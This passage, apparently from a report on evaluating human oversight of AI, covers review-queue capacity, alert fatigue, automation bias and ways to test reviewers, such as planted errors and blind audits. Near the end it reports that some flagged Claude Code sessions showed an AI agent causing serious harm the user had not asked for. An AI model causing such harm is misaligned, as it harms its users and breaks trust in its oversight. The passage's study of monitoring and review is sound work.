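The follow-up also showed that timers work less well when people do several things at once. Developers often started an AI agent on one task and turned to another while they waited, and some found it hard to report how long each had taken. A claims handler who opens the next file while the AI finishes a draft has the same problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate working time from the messages that seven of its staff typed to a coding agent over a month. This method doesn't need self-reports, but it leaves out work done with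 other tools, and AI-generated messages can look as if a person typed them.

People may also answer a different question from the one the evaluator meant to ask. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was three times, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR suspects that people take on extra tasks because AI makes them quick. For example, someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard would report a huge gain in speed if the work would otherwise have taken days, even if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The respondents were not a random sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

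METR's staff, who knew about the gap in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Self-reports have since become more extreme. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data that autumn, treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff had given them with little thought and because a gain for one person does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

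## Measuring exception load

Operations researchers, who study how work flows through organisations, first ask whether an office has enough reviewers. Timing single reviews, however accurately, doesn't show this. They hold that even a careful reviewer with a good screen fails when more items arrive than she can examine, so an organisation should measure its capacity for review before it judges its reviewers.

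Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition as an inequality. If *V* is the number of items that need review in a period, *L* the staff time that a proper review of one item takes, and *C* the staff time available, then proper review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

When the load exceeds capacity, either some items get no review or each gets less than it needs. Suppose a proper check of a draft against the policy takes 12 minutes. Checking all 2,000 drafts in the insurer's office would take 400 hours a day, but the office has 30 hours, enough to check 7.5% of the drafts.

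Naito's model is theoretical, but Naito cites evidence from patent offices on the effects of time pressure. Examiners who are promoted get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### What to count

An item can become an exception for several reasons. The AI system may have low confidence in its draft. The draft may fail a fixed rule, for example by proposing a payment above the policy's limit. Data such as a receipt may be missing. After the decision has gone out, the customer may complain or formally ask for a new decision (an appeal).

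The office should count these types separately because they need different remedies. A better claim form reduces missing data but doesn't address low confidence. Complaints and appeals also arrive late, sometimes by months, and include errors the system never flagged, so an office that flags fewer drafts may look less busy until the complaints come in.

Seven measures describe the load:

- The arrival rate is the number of new exceptions a day.
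- Handling time is the staff time an exception takes from first opening to final decision. It includes phone calls and handovers as well as the time to correct the item.
- The backlog is the number of exceptions still open at the end of the day.
- The age of the oldest item is the time since the longest-waiting open exception arrived.
- Missed deadlines are decisions that go out after the legal or promised date.
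- Repeat exceptions are items that come back after someone has closed them, or that the system flags again for the same reason.
- The share that needed a person is the share of exceptions in which the reviewer had to change the draft or supply something the system lacked.

### The insurer's queue

The office installs a filter that flags 80 of the 100 wrong drafts each day, along with 80 right ones, so half of the 160 exceptions need a person. Reviewing all 160 at 12 minutes each takes 32 hours. The 30 hours available each day cover only 150, so the backlog grows by ten items a day.

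A shortfall of two hours is easy to overlook. After 15 working days, 150 items are waiting, and a new exception waits one day before anyone opens it. If the office promises a decision within ten working days and handlers take items in order, the wait won't reach that limit until about day 150. A manager who tracked only missed deadlines would see none for seven months, although the backlog had been growing since the first week.

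If handlers pick the easy claims first, the average wait can look acceptable while the hard claims get older, so the age of the oldest item is worth recording.

A steady backlog can also hide a drop in checking time. If handlers cut their checks from 12 minutes to 11 minutes 15 seconds, they finish all 160 items in 30 hours and the backlog stops growing. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, and the checks can get shorter again if load rises further. An office should therefore track handling time alongside the backlog, and repeat its known-error test when handling time falls.

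If the office dropped the filter and gave each of the 2,000 drafts 54 seconds, the shortage of time would be much worse. It would never create a backlog, though, because a reviewer can always finish a draft on time by approving it.

Errors that the filter misses also create work. It leaves 20 wrong drafts unflagged each day. If half of the customers who receive them complain and each complaint takes 30 minutes to handle, the daily load rises from 32 hours to 37.

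### Why delay rises before capacity runs out

Utilisation is exception load expressed as a ratio. In the office it is 32/30, or 107%. A queue with random arrivals has a stable length only when utilisation is below 100%, and even then waits can be long.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to AI-assisted work. For one server, which can be a person or a team treated as a single unit,

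mean wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × mean handling time.

Here *ρ* is utilisation, and *c* is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their mean, which measures how much they vary. In the simplest textbook case, handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short items and a few very long ones, so *c* is 1 and the middle term drops out. The mean wait is then 4 handling times at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If one handler spends an average of 12 minutes per item, those waits are 48 minutes, 1 hour 48 minutes and 3 hours 48 minutes.

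These figures assume that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the handler takes them in order, that no item leaves the queue unfinished and that the system has run long enough to settle. If every item took the same time, the waits would be half as long. Waits are also shorter at the same utilisation when several handlers share one queue, although they still climb steeply near 100%. Waits are longer when items arrive together, as claims do after a storm. The multiples of 4 and 19 therefore show roughly how waits grow with utilisation, and an office shouldn't use them as a forecast.

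The curve is steep because a busy team has little spare time to recover from a bad day. Suppose exceptions normally fill 24 of the office's 30 hours a day (80%) and then double for one day. The team ends that day 18 hours behind and, with six spare hours a day, catches up in three days. If exceptions normally fill 28.5 hours (95%), the same doubling leaves the team 27 hours behind, and with 1.5 spare hours a day it needs 18 days to catch up.

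Variation in handling time also matters, and AI can increase it. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an average of one hour by hand and 51 minutes with AI. With AI, most tasks need only a 30-minute review, but 15% contain an error that slips through and causes long rework. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, despite AI's shorter average handling time. AI shortens the wait only when arrivals exceed about three every four hours, which is close to the manual team's capacity. The numbers are illustrative, and real tools may do better or worse, but an office that records only its mean handling time can't tell whether AI shortens or lengthens its waits.

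Their model also predicts that a reviewer who weighs the harm from delay against the harm from errors will check fewer drafts when the queue is long, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one illustration, when risky drafts become more common, the reviewer goes from checking any draft with at least an 11% chance of error to checking only those above 33%. Her choice is rational, but she passes more drafts unchecked when more of them are wrong. If real reviewers behave at all like this, a low catch rate in an overloaded office may be a staffing problem that looks like automation bias, and training would do little to fix it.

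### Setting the flagging threshold

A filter usually flags a draft when its estimated risk of error passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of wrong drafts that go unreviewed but increases the exception load. The table shows the office's current setting and three hypothetical alternatives.

| Threshold | Wrong drafts flagged | Right drafts flagged | Hours needed | Utilisation | Wrong drafts unseen |
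|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 40 |
| Medium | 70 | 50 | 24 | 80% | 30 |
| Present | 80 | 80 | 32 | 107% | 20 |
| Low | 90 | 210 | 60 | 200% | 10 |

Each step down takes more review time per additional wrong draft than the one before. Moving from medium to present sends reviewers ten more wrong drafts and adds eight hours of work, or 48 minutes per wrong draft. Moving from present to low sends them another ten and adds 28 hours, or nearly three hours per wrong draft.

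With 30 staff hours, the office can sustain the medium setting, but ten more errors a day would go unseen than now. To keep the present setting and run at 80%, it would need 40 hours. A filter that flagged the same wrong drafts but fewer right ones would also help. The office needs a random sample of unflagged drafts to fill in the last column, because the filter's records don't show which errors it missed.

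The best threshold may change from day to day. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models an AI system that passes risky cases to a fixed team of experts. It proves that the threshold with the lowest total cost rises as the backlog grows, because each extra case then delays more of the others. The threshold falls when the AI system becomes less reliable, for example after a change in the kinds of cases, because the same risk score then corresponds to a higher actual chance of error.

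An office can need both adjustments at once. When the AI system gets worse, more drafts need review, and the team may already be at capacity. Wang and Rachev find that once arrivals and unreliability together pass a certain point, no threshold can keep errors within a safe limit without the queue growing endlessly. At that point, only more capacity, less work or a better AI system will help.

The model assumes that the controller knows at once when the AI system has become less reliable, but a real office may find out weeks later from complaints. A threshold that rises automatically with the backlog also hides overload, because the queue stays short while more wrong drafts go out. If an office uses such a rule, it should log every change to the threshold and report the number of unflagged drafts along with the backlog.

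### Alert fatigue and alarm limits

Hospitals and industrial plants had to deal with too many machine-generated warnings long before language models existed. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. *Alert fatigue* is the usual name for people responding less to warnings as they receive more of them. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, doctors at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

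Many of the alerts are false alarms, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. But overriding can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a study from January 2026, warns that clinicians may then overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

The remedy for alert fatigue depends on whether it comes from the number of alerts or from long exposure to them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who received one more reminder per patient visit were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats (reminders about the same patient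 in the same year) was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of acceptance.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to six new reminders also didn't decline over time, although they should have if people simply get used to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so the question remains open. They also measured workload in yearly totals, which can't show how rushed a particular day was.

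These are correlations, and clicking through a reminder is quicker than checking a claim. Still, repeated flags are easy to remove. If a claims filter flags the same missing receipt every time someone opens the file, removing the duplicates loses no information and may make handlers take the other flags more seriously.

Industrial plants went further and set numerical limits on alarms. The best-known sources are the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of a guide usually called EEMUA 191. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day, one every ten minutes, with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. The recommended peak was ten alarms in ten minutes, while the power industry's actual peak was 350.

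IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on both documents, defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. This lower threshold keeps the plant from switching in and out of its emergency routine when the rate fluctuates around ten.

The alarm targets themselves don't transfer to a claims office. Emerson, which sells control systems, says in *Alarm management by numbers* that they rest largely on the practical experience of the firms on the committees that wrote them. They were also set for alarms, many of which need only a quick response. A handler who spends 12 minutes on each exception can finish five an hour, below the 12 new alarms an hour that Emerson reports as the most an operator can manage.

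An office can borrow the method of limiting how many exceptions each person receives over a short period and planning for when that limit is exceeded. A daily total of 120 exceptions may fit the available hours, but if 90 arrive between 9 and 10 a.m., handlers will be under pressure for much of the day. The office could define in advance what counts as a flood of exceptions, such as one that follows a storm, and decide who will help and which decisions can wait.

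When engineers calculate how likely a plant is to fail dangerously, they count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard. *Demystifying alarm management standards*, an industry white paper, notes that some plants assume an unrealistic chance of the operator failing to respond, especially where alarm rates have exceeded the manageable maximum. An insurer that counts human review as a safeguard makes the same mistake if it measures reviewers' catch rate on a quiet day and applies it to the week after a storm.

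### Queues of AI-written code

The most detailed recent evidence on AI review queues comes from software companies. Developers propose changes to a program in pull requests, which colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the product. AI has made pull requests much quicker to write.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were writing 44.3 a month each, 2.09 times the 21.2 they wrote in early 2025.

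The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of human reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures fit the view that capacity comes first. By rough arithmetic, 21% of the larger volume is about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, not much more than the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. A comment is only a rough sign of care, since a reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add.

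Waiting times alone would have given a false picture of recovery. He and colleagues found that the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with substantive human review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed that kind of review, so an office should report waiting times together with the share of items that people actually reviewed.

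### What flat revert rates show

He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. A reader could conclude that the lost human review had added little to quality, or that the AI reviewers replaced it well.

Both explanations are possible, but the revert rate can't confirm either. The merge rate is even less informative, because a review step that approves nearly everything also produces a high merge rate. A revert happens only when a change is faulty and someone notices. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and colleagues notice 60% of the faults, so they revert 3% of changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 10% and colleagues notice only 30% of the faults, they still revert 3%, but the share of changes with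 an unnoticed fault rises from 2% to 7%.

The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. If volume triples at the same revert rate, the company has three times as many reverts, and its customers may suffer three times as many faults. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change, which the revert rate doesn't count. After adopting AI, developers opened about 2.6 times as many bug fixes each month, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones, but they found that developers opened no more fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change than their generally higher activity would explain.

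The flat rate is reasonable evidence against a surge in faults that people quickly notice. He et al. say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, and they can't rule out harm to quality. In a claims office, the nearest equivalent of a revert is a reopened claim, and customers who were overpaid seldom ask to have their claims reopened.

### Adding AI reviewers or limiting arrivals

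The company He and colleagues studied was unusually keen on AI, but reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. In the same group, 47% said their reviews now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, and 19% said less often. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and the answers are self-reports.

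Developers who used AI to help with reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest people turn to it first. Yet 78% of respondents thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, so it may help with each review without reducing the queue.

Faster review can attract more work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects on GitHub that adopted its AI reviewer in 2025. Pull requests written by people went through faster, but those from automated accounts took longer. Submissions rose sharply at first, and submissions from automated accounts stayed high, so maintainers had more to review.

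Teams can instead limit how much AI output arrives. *Pomona* (2026) describes an AI tool at Bloomberg that proposes small improvements to code. The first team to adopt it started each run by hand and aimed for one pull request a day. It received 39 in 55 working days and closed them all, accepting 32. The team could limit the number it received because the improvements were optional. An insurer has to decide every claim, but it can wait to extend AI drafting to a new type of claim until reviewers have cleared the exceptions from the last type.

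Naito argues that limits on arrivals matter most where anyone can submit and AI makes submitting easy. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years, while slowing the growth has a more lasting effect. Naito gives the example of Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. The number of policies an insurer has sold partly limits its claims, but it limits complaints and appeals less, since a customer with a chatbot can write several in an afternoon. An insurer should therefore track the arrival rate of complaints and appeals separately.

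## Whether tests or everyday records show how reviewers perform

Most measures of exception load come from logs that an office keeps anyway. Those logs also record every decision reviewers make, so the office might not need tests with known errors.

People who trust records over tests point out that tests are artificial. Reviewers often know or guess that they are being tested, no customer receives the result, and the evaluator has usually put in far more errors than reviewers would see on an ordinary day. Logs cost almost nothing, cover the night shift and the week after a storm, and record what people did when they had other things to worry about. In medicine, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, proposes evaluating override rates as a safety indicator but notes that the idea still needs prospective validation.

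People who trust tests reply that the log doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed, which is the number the office most needs. A reviewer who accepts a wrong draft leaves the same entry as one who accepts a right draft, so collecting more entries doesn't help the office count the missed errors.

### What the override rate leaves open

The override rate, *o* = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*, counts caught errors and spoiled drafts together. The insurer's known-error test implied that reviewers caught 60 errors and spoiled 76 correct decisions a day. These would appear in the log as 136 overrides in 2,000 drafts, or 6.8%. A reviewer who caught every error and spoiled nothing would produce the same rate if the AI system got 6.8% of its drafts wrong.

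Knowing the AI's error rate doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an audit establishes that 100 drafts a day are wrong. The 136 overrides could be 100 catches and 36 spoiled drafts, in which case 36 wrong decisions go out. They could also be 136 spoiled drafts and no catches, in which case 236 go out. Since the spoiled drafts are whatever remains of the overrides after the catches, (1 − *e*)*f* = *o* − *eh*, and if reviewers properly correct the errors they catch,

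residual error rate = *e* + *o* − 2*eh*.

The office can take *o* from its log and *e* from an audit, but to measure *h* it needs drafts that someone has identified as wrong.

Trends in overrides are no easier to interpret. Suppose overrides fall from 136 a day to 108. The AI system may have improved, so that only 50 drafts are wrong. If reviewers catch 30 of these and wrongly change 78 correct drafts, the office sends out 98 wrong decisions. Or the system may still get 100 drafts wrong while the reviewers' catch rate has dropped to 32%. They then catch 32 and wrongly change 76 correct drafts, and 144 wrong decisions go out.

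Still, a log can be evidence that a test is misleading. Reviewers in the test wrongly overrode 4% of correct drafts. If they do the same at work, and are at least as likely to override a wrong draft, their override rate can't fall below 4% even if the AI stops making mistakes. A logged rate of 3% would mean that they override drafts less often at work than they did in the test. They would probably also catch a smaller share of wrong drafts at work, because the rates at which reviewers override correct and wrong drafts tend to rise and fall together.

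### Approval rates and review times

An approval rate is often 100% minus the override rate, and it has the same weakness. Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The company thinks this suggests that many people approve without reading. They may well, but if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who judged every command perfectly would approve 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points less than a user who approved everything.

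Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject a sound plan because they want something else, which is less likely with a single routine command, so the figures for plans and commands don't measure the same kind of objection.

Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although the people who got that far may have differed from the rest. Testers had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands, a figure that means little without a false-alarm rate. Despite these limitations,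 the test provides evidence of how often reviewers miss danger, which the 97% does not measure.

Review times are ambiguous as well. An average of 54 seconds could mean that everyone reads for 54 seconds, or that half the team reads for 100 seconds and the other half clicks after eight. The office can tell these cases apart by looking at the spread of times, but it can't tell from the times alone whether a quick reviewer is missing anything.

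People also search for less time when there is less to find. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers look for a faint letter T on a noisy background. Volunteers took 13.5 seconds on average to decide that an image had no T when 4% of the images contained one, and 22.8 seconds when extra images raised the share to 44%. Review times may therefore fall after an AI system improves, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Chen and Howe also cite earlier work in which making people search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult task.

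### How rare errors affect attention

The objection to tests is strongest where errors are rare in everyday work. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) compared common and rare targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of the same problem, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. People could look at each image for as long as they liked, so a time limit did not cause the misses.

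Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In simple searches, some misses are slips by people who have got used to answering "no", and letting them correct their last answer removes these. Chen and Howe report that this doesn't work for harder searches, where people seem to demand stronger evidence before answering "yes". Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people and targets in either 10% or 50% of images.

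Experts show a similar pattern in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists, who knew it was a study, read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

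The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Every laboratory reader found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, and at least one of the six readers found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% at work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures allow a rough calculation of two measures from signal detection theory. The criterion, *c*, rises from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, so the radiologists were more reluctant to object in the clinic. Sensitivity, *d′*, falls from about 1.8 to 1.4, which suggests that they also distinguished cancer from healthy tissue less well there. Neither estimate is precise, because the calculation pools different groups of readers.

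Evans and colleagues attribute the misses to rarity, but the clinic also had interruptions and a full day's workload, unlike the laboratory, and these could have increased misses too. The size of the gap matters more than its cause to an office that wants to know whether a test score will carry over to work. Here, a laboratory test would have shown a miss rate well under half the real one.

The gap may be smaller at the insurer, because 5% of its drafts are wrong, a much higher rate than that of breast cancer, and checking a letter against a policy doesn't involve searching for a faint shape. But that 5% can include many kinds of error that are each rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27%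 of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rare items may also be unfamiliar and harder to recognise. At the insurer, a misapplied flood exclusion might turn up once in 1,000 drafts, and a reviewer who is used to finding wrong dates may not be looking for it.

The pattern of failures matters as well as their number. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people a flight simulation with several tasks, one of which an automated system handled. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. The difference disappeared when watching the system was their only task. A short test with a plainly erratic AI and no other tasks will therefore tend to make reviewers look more vigilant than they are.

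### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Other features of a test can shift the result in the opposite direction. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

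| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of the cases that the AI had labelled wrongly wrong themselves. The experiment compared good advice with bad, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from losing a helpful suggestion. Sánchez accepts that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to automation bias but rejects it as an estimate for routine screening, because the AI erred far more often than systems in clinical use and no patient's care depended on the answers. It is hard to tell whether the experiment overstates or understates the bias in routine screening. Frequent errors should have put readers on guard, but the opening run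 of correct suggestions and the lack of consequences could have made them less careful.

Experience also protects reviewers more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the relevant scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without it. The exact percentages are uncertain because each of these groups had 30 readings, but an office can't assume from a study of a different job that its own senior staff will resist bad advice.

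Tests can also reveal failures that reviewers don't notice and therefore don't record. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. An ordinary log would have recorded these omission errors as agreement between the reader and the AI.

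### Teachers and harsh grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people defer to AI more than to a colleague who makes the same mistake. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so a teacher could work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposal too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to either a colleague or an AI grader.

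When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points away if it was labelled as an AI's. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raised the difference to 0.30 points, which Goulas and colleagues report as a 22% larger gap. The unadjusted difference is about 14%. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.63 points in one direction to 0.41 in the other, but in a model combining both groups, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error.

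Much of the teachers' error was unrelated to AI, since they still ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient one when the proposal carried a colleague's name. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. To attribute missed errors to automation, an office would therefore need to show some reviewers the same drafts under a colleague's name.

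The teachers' opinions were a poor guide to their behaviour. On a scale from −5 to 5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged about −1, and they rated the AI grader's ability below a colleague's. Yet they left more of the harsh grade in place when it came from the AI than when it came from a colleague. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Their analysis links most of the effect to perceived ability, but this is hard to reconcile with the AI's lower ability ratings. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because teachers gave the ratings after grading.

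The teachers faced no real student and had the marked answers in front of them, so the experiment can't predict how many errors they would miss in unmarked homework. But it gives the insurer a reason to report its catch rate separately for wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. If handlers also find strict AI decisions more credible, the log will contain few overturned refusals, and a manager may take that as proof that the refusals were right.

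### Planting errors in everyday work

Airports test screening officers during their ordinary work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs onto images of real passengers' bags. Many countries require its use, and airports also use the results to identify officers who detect too few threats.

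The method depends on the planted items looking real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some projected images contain visible faults or implausible situations. A screener who recognises the fakes could score well and still miss a real knife. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms invented names, dates of birth and suitable medical histories. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Evans and colleagues suggest using this method for routine audits.

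Planting errors is easier for the insurer than it was for the hospital. Adding five wrong drafts a day would raise the share of wrong drafts from 5% to about 5.2%, which nobody is likely to notice. Reviewing them would take less than five minutes a day, and the office would have 300 known errors after 60 working days. Planting five a day would be a poor way to test for an error that normally occurs once a week, because it would make that error 26 times as common.

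Planting many errors can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In the experiments by Chen and Howe, volunteers knew that extra images had been added to make targets more common, and they received feedback on those images. They found more of the ordinary targets but probably also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they became better at telling targets from other images. An office that plants many errors in one week will measure its reviewers while they are unusually suspicious. Planting a few errors throughout the year measures their performance under normal working conditions.

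### Blind second review

Planted errors cover only the mistakes somebody thought to plant. To find others, the office can draw a random sample of finished drafts and have a senior handler decide each claim again from the file. The senior handler should see neither the AI's draft nor the first reviewer's decision, since either could influence the result.

The sample has to include accepted drafts. On the insurer's typical day, reviewers accept 1,864 drafts, of which 40 are wrong, and override 136, of which 76 had been right. An audit of overrides alone would find the spoiled drafts but none of the missed errors. If the office samples 600 accepted drafts and 100 overridden ones over several months, it should find about 13 missed errors and 56 spoiled drafts. Scaling these counts up to the daily totals gives estimates of *e*, *h* and *f* without planting test cases.

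At 12 minutes each, 700 claims take 140 hours. Even then, the most important result is imprecise, because 13 errors in 600 drafts are consistent with about 21 to 69 missed errors a day.

A second reviewer can also make the same mistake as the first. BreastScreen Victoria, in Australia, has two radiologists read each mammogram and calls in a third when they disagree. Chen and Howe doubt how much this reduces misses, because earlier experiments on rare targets found that two searchers tend to miss the same things. Suppose the insurer's first reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors, and its second reviewers find only 12 of the 40 that were missed. The office would then count 72 errors and calculate a catch rate of 60/72, or 83%, when the true figure is 60%. Second reviewers therefore need more time and better access to evidence than the people they are checking.

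Knowing what happened later can bias a second review. Radiologists sometimes re-examine old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers originally missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the second reader knows about the diagnosis. A handler who knows that a customer won an appeal will likewise find the flaw in the original decision more easily, so the audit should mix appealed claims with others and omit the appeal outcomes.

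### Evidence that arrives later

Later outcomes are much less artificial than tests because they are what the organisation is trying to improve. A well-established example in breast screening is the interval cancer, which a woman or her doctor finds between a clear screening result and her next appointment. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with standard double reading. The trial showed that the AI-supported process was no worse, within a margin set in advance, but did not show that it was better. This is good evidence about the whole process under real conditions, but it took a very large trial and a long wait, and it doesn't separate the readers' contribution from the AI's.

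A bad outcome is not always a reviewer's mistake. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, re-examined the mammograms for 158 interval cancers and classed only 26% as missed at the previous screening. In 58% the earlier images showed no suspicious signs, and the remaining 16% did not show up on a mammogram even at diagnosis. An insurer that counted every successful appeal as a missed error could overstate reviewers' mistakes to a similar degree, because customers often win by sending a document that the reviewer never had. To count those mistakes correctly, the insurer would need to check what was in the file on the day of the decision.

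Counting bad outcomes can also leave out real misses. *ESR Essentials*, more recent European guidance, reports that 30% to 50% of cancers detected at screening were already visible on the preceding mammogram. A count of interval cancers alone would not include these.

Outcome records also depend on which users ended up in each group. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These sessions involved real work, unlike the test with paid testers. But the company didn't assign users to the two modes at random, an AI model graded the harm, and both percentages exclude sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

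### A live trial that looked for copied advice

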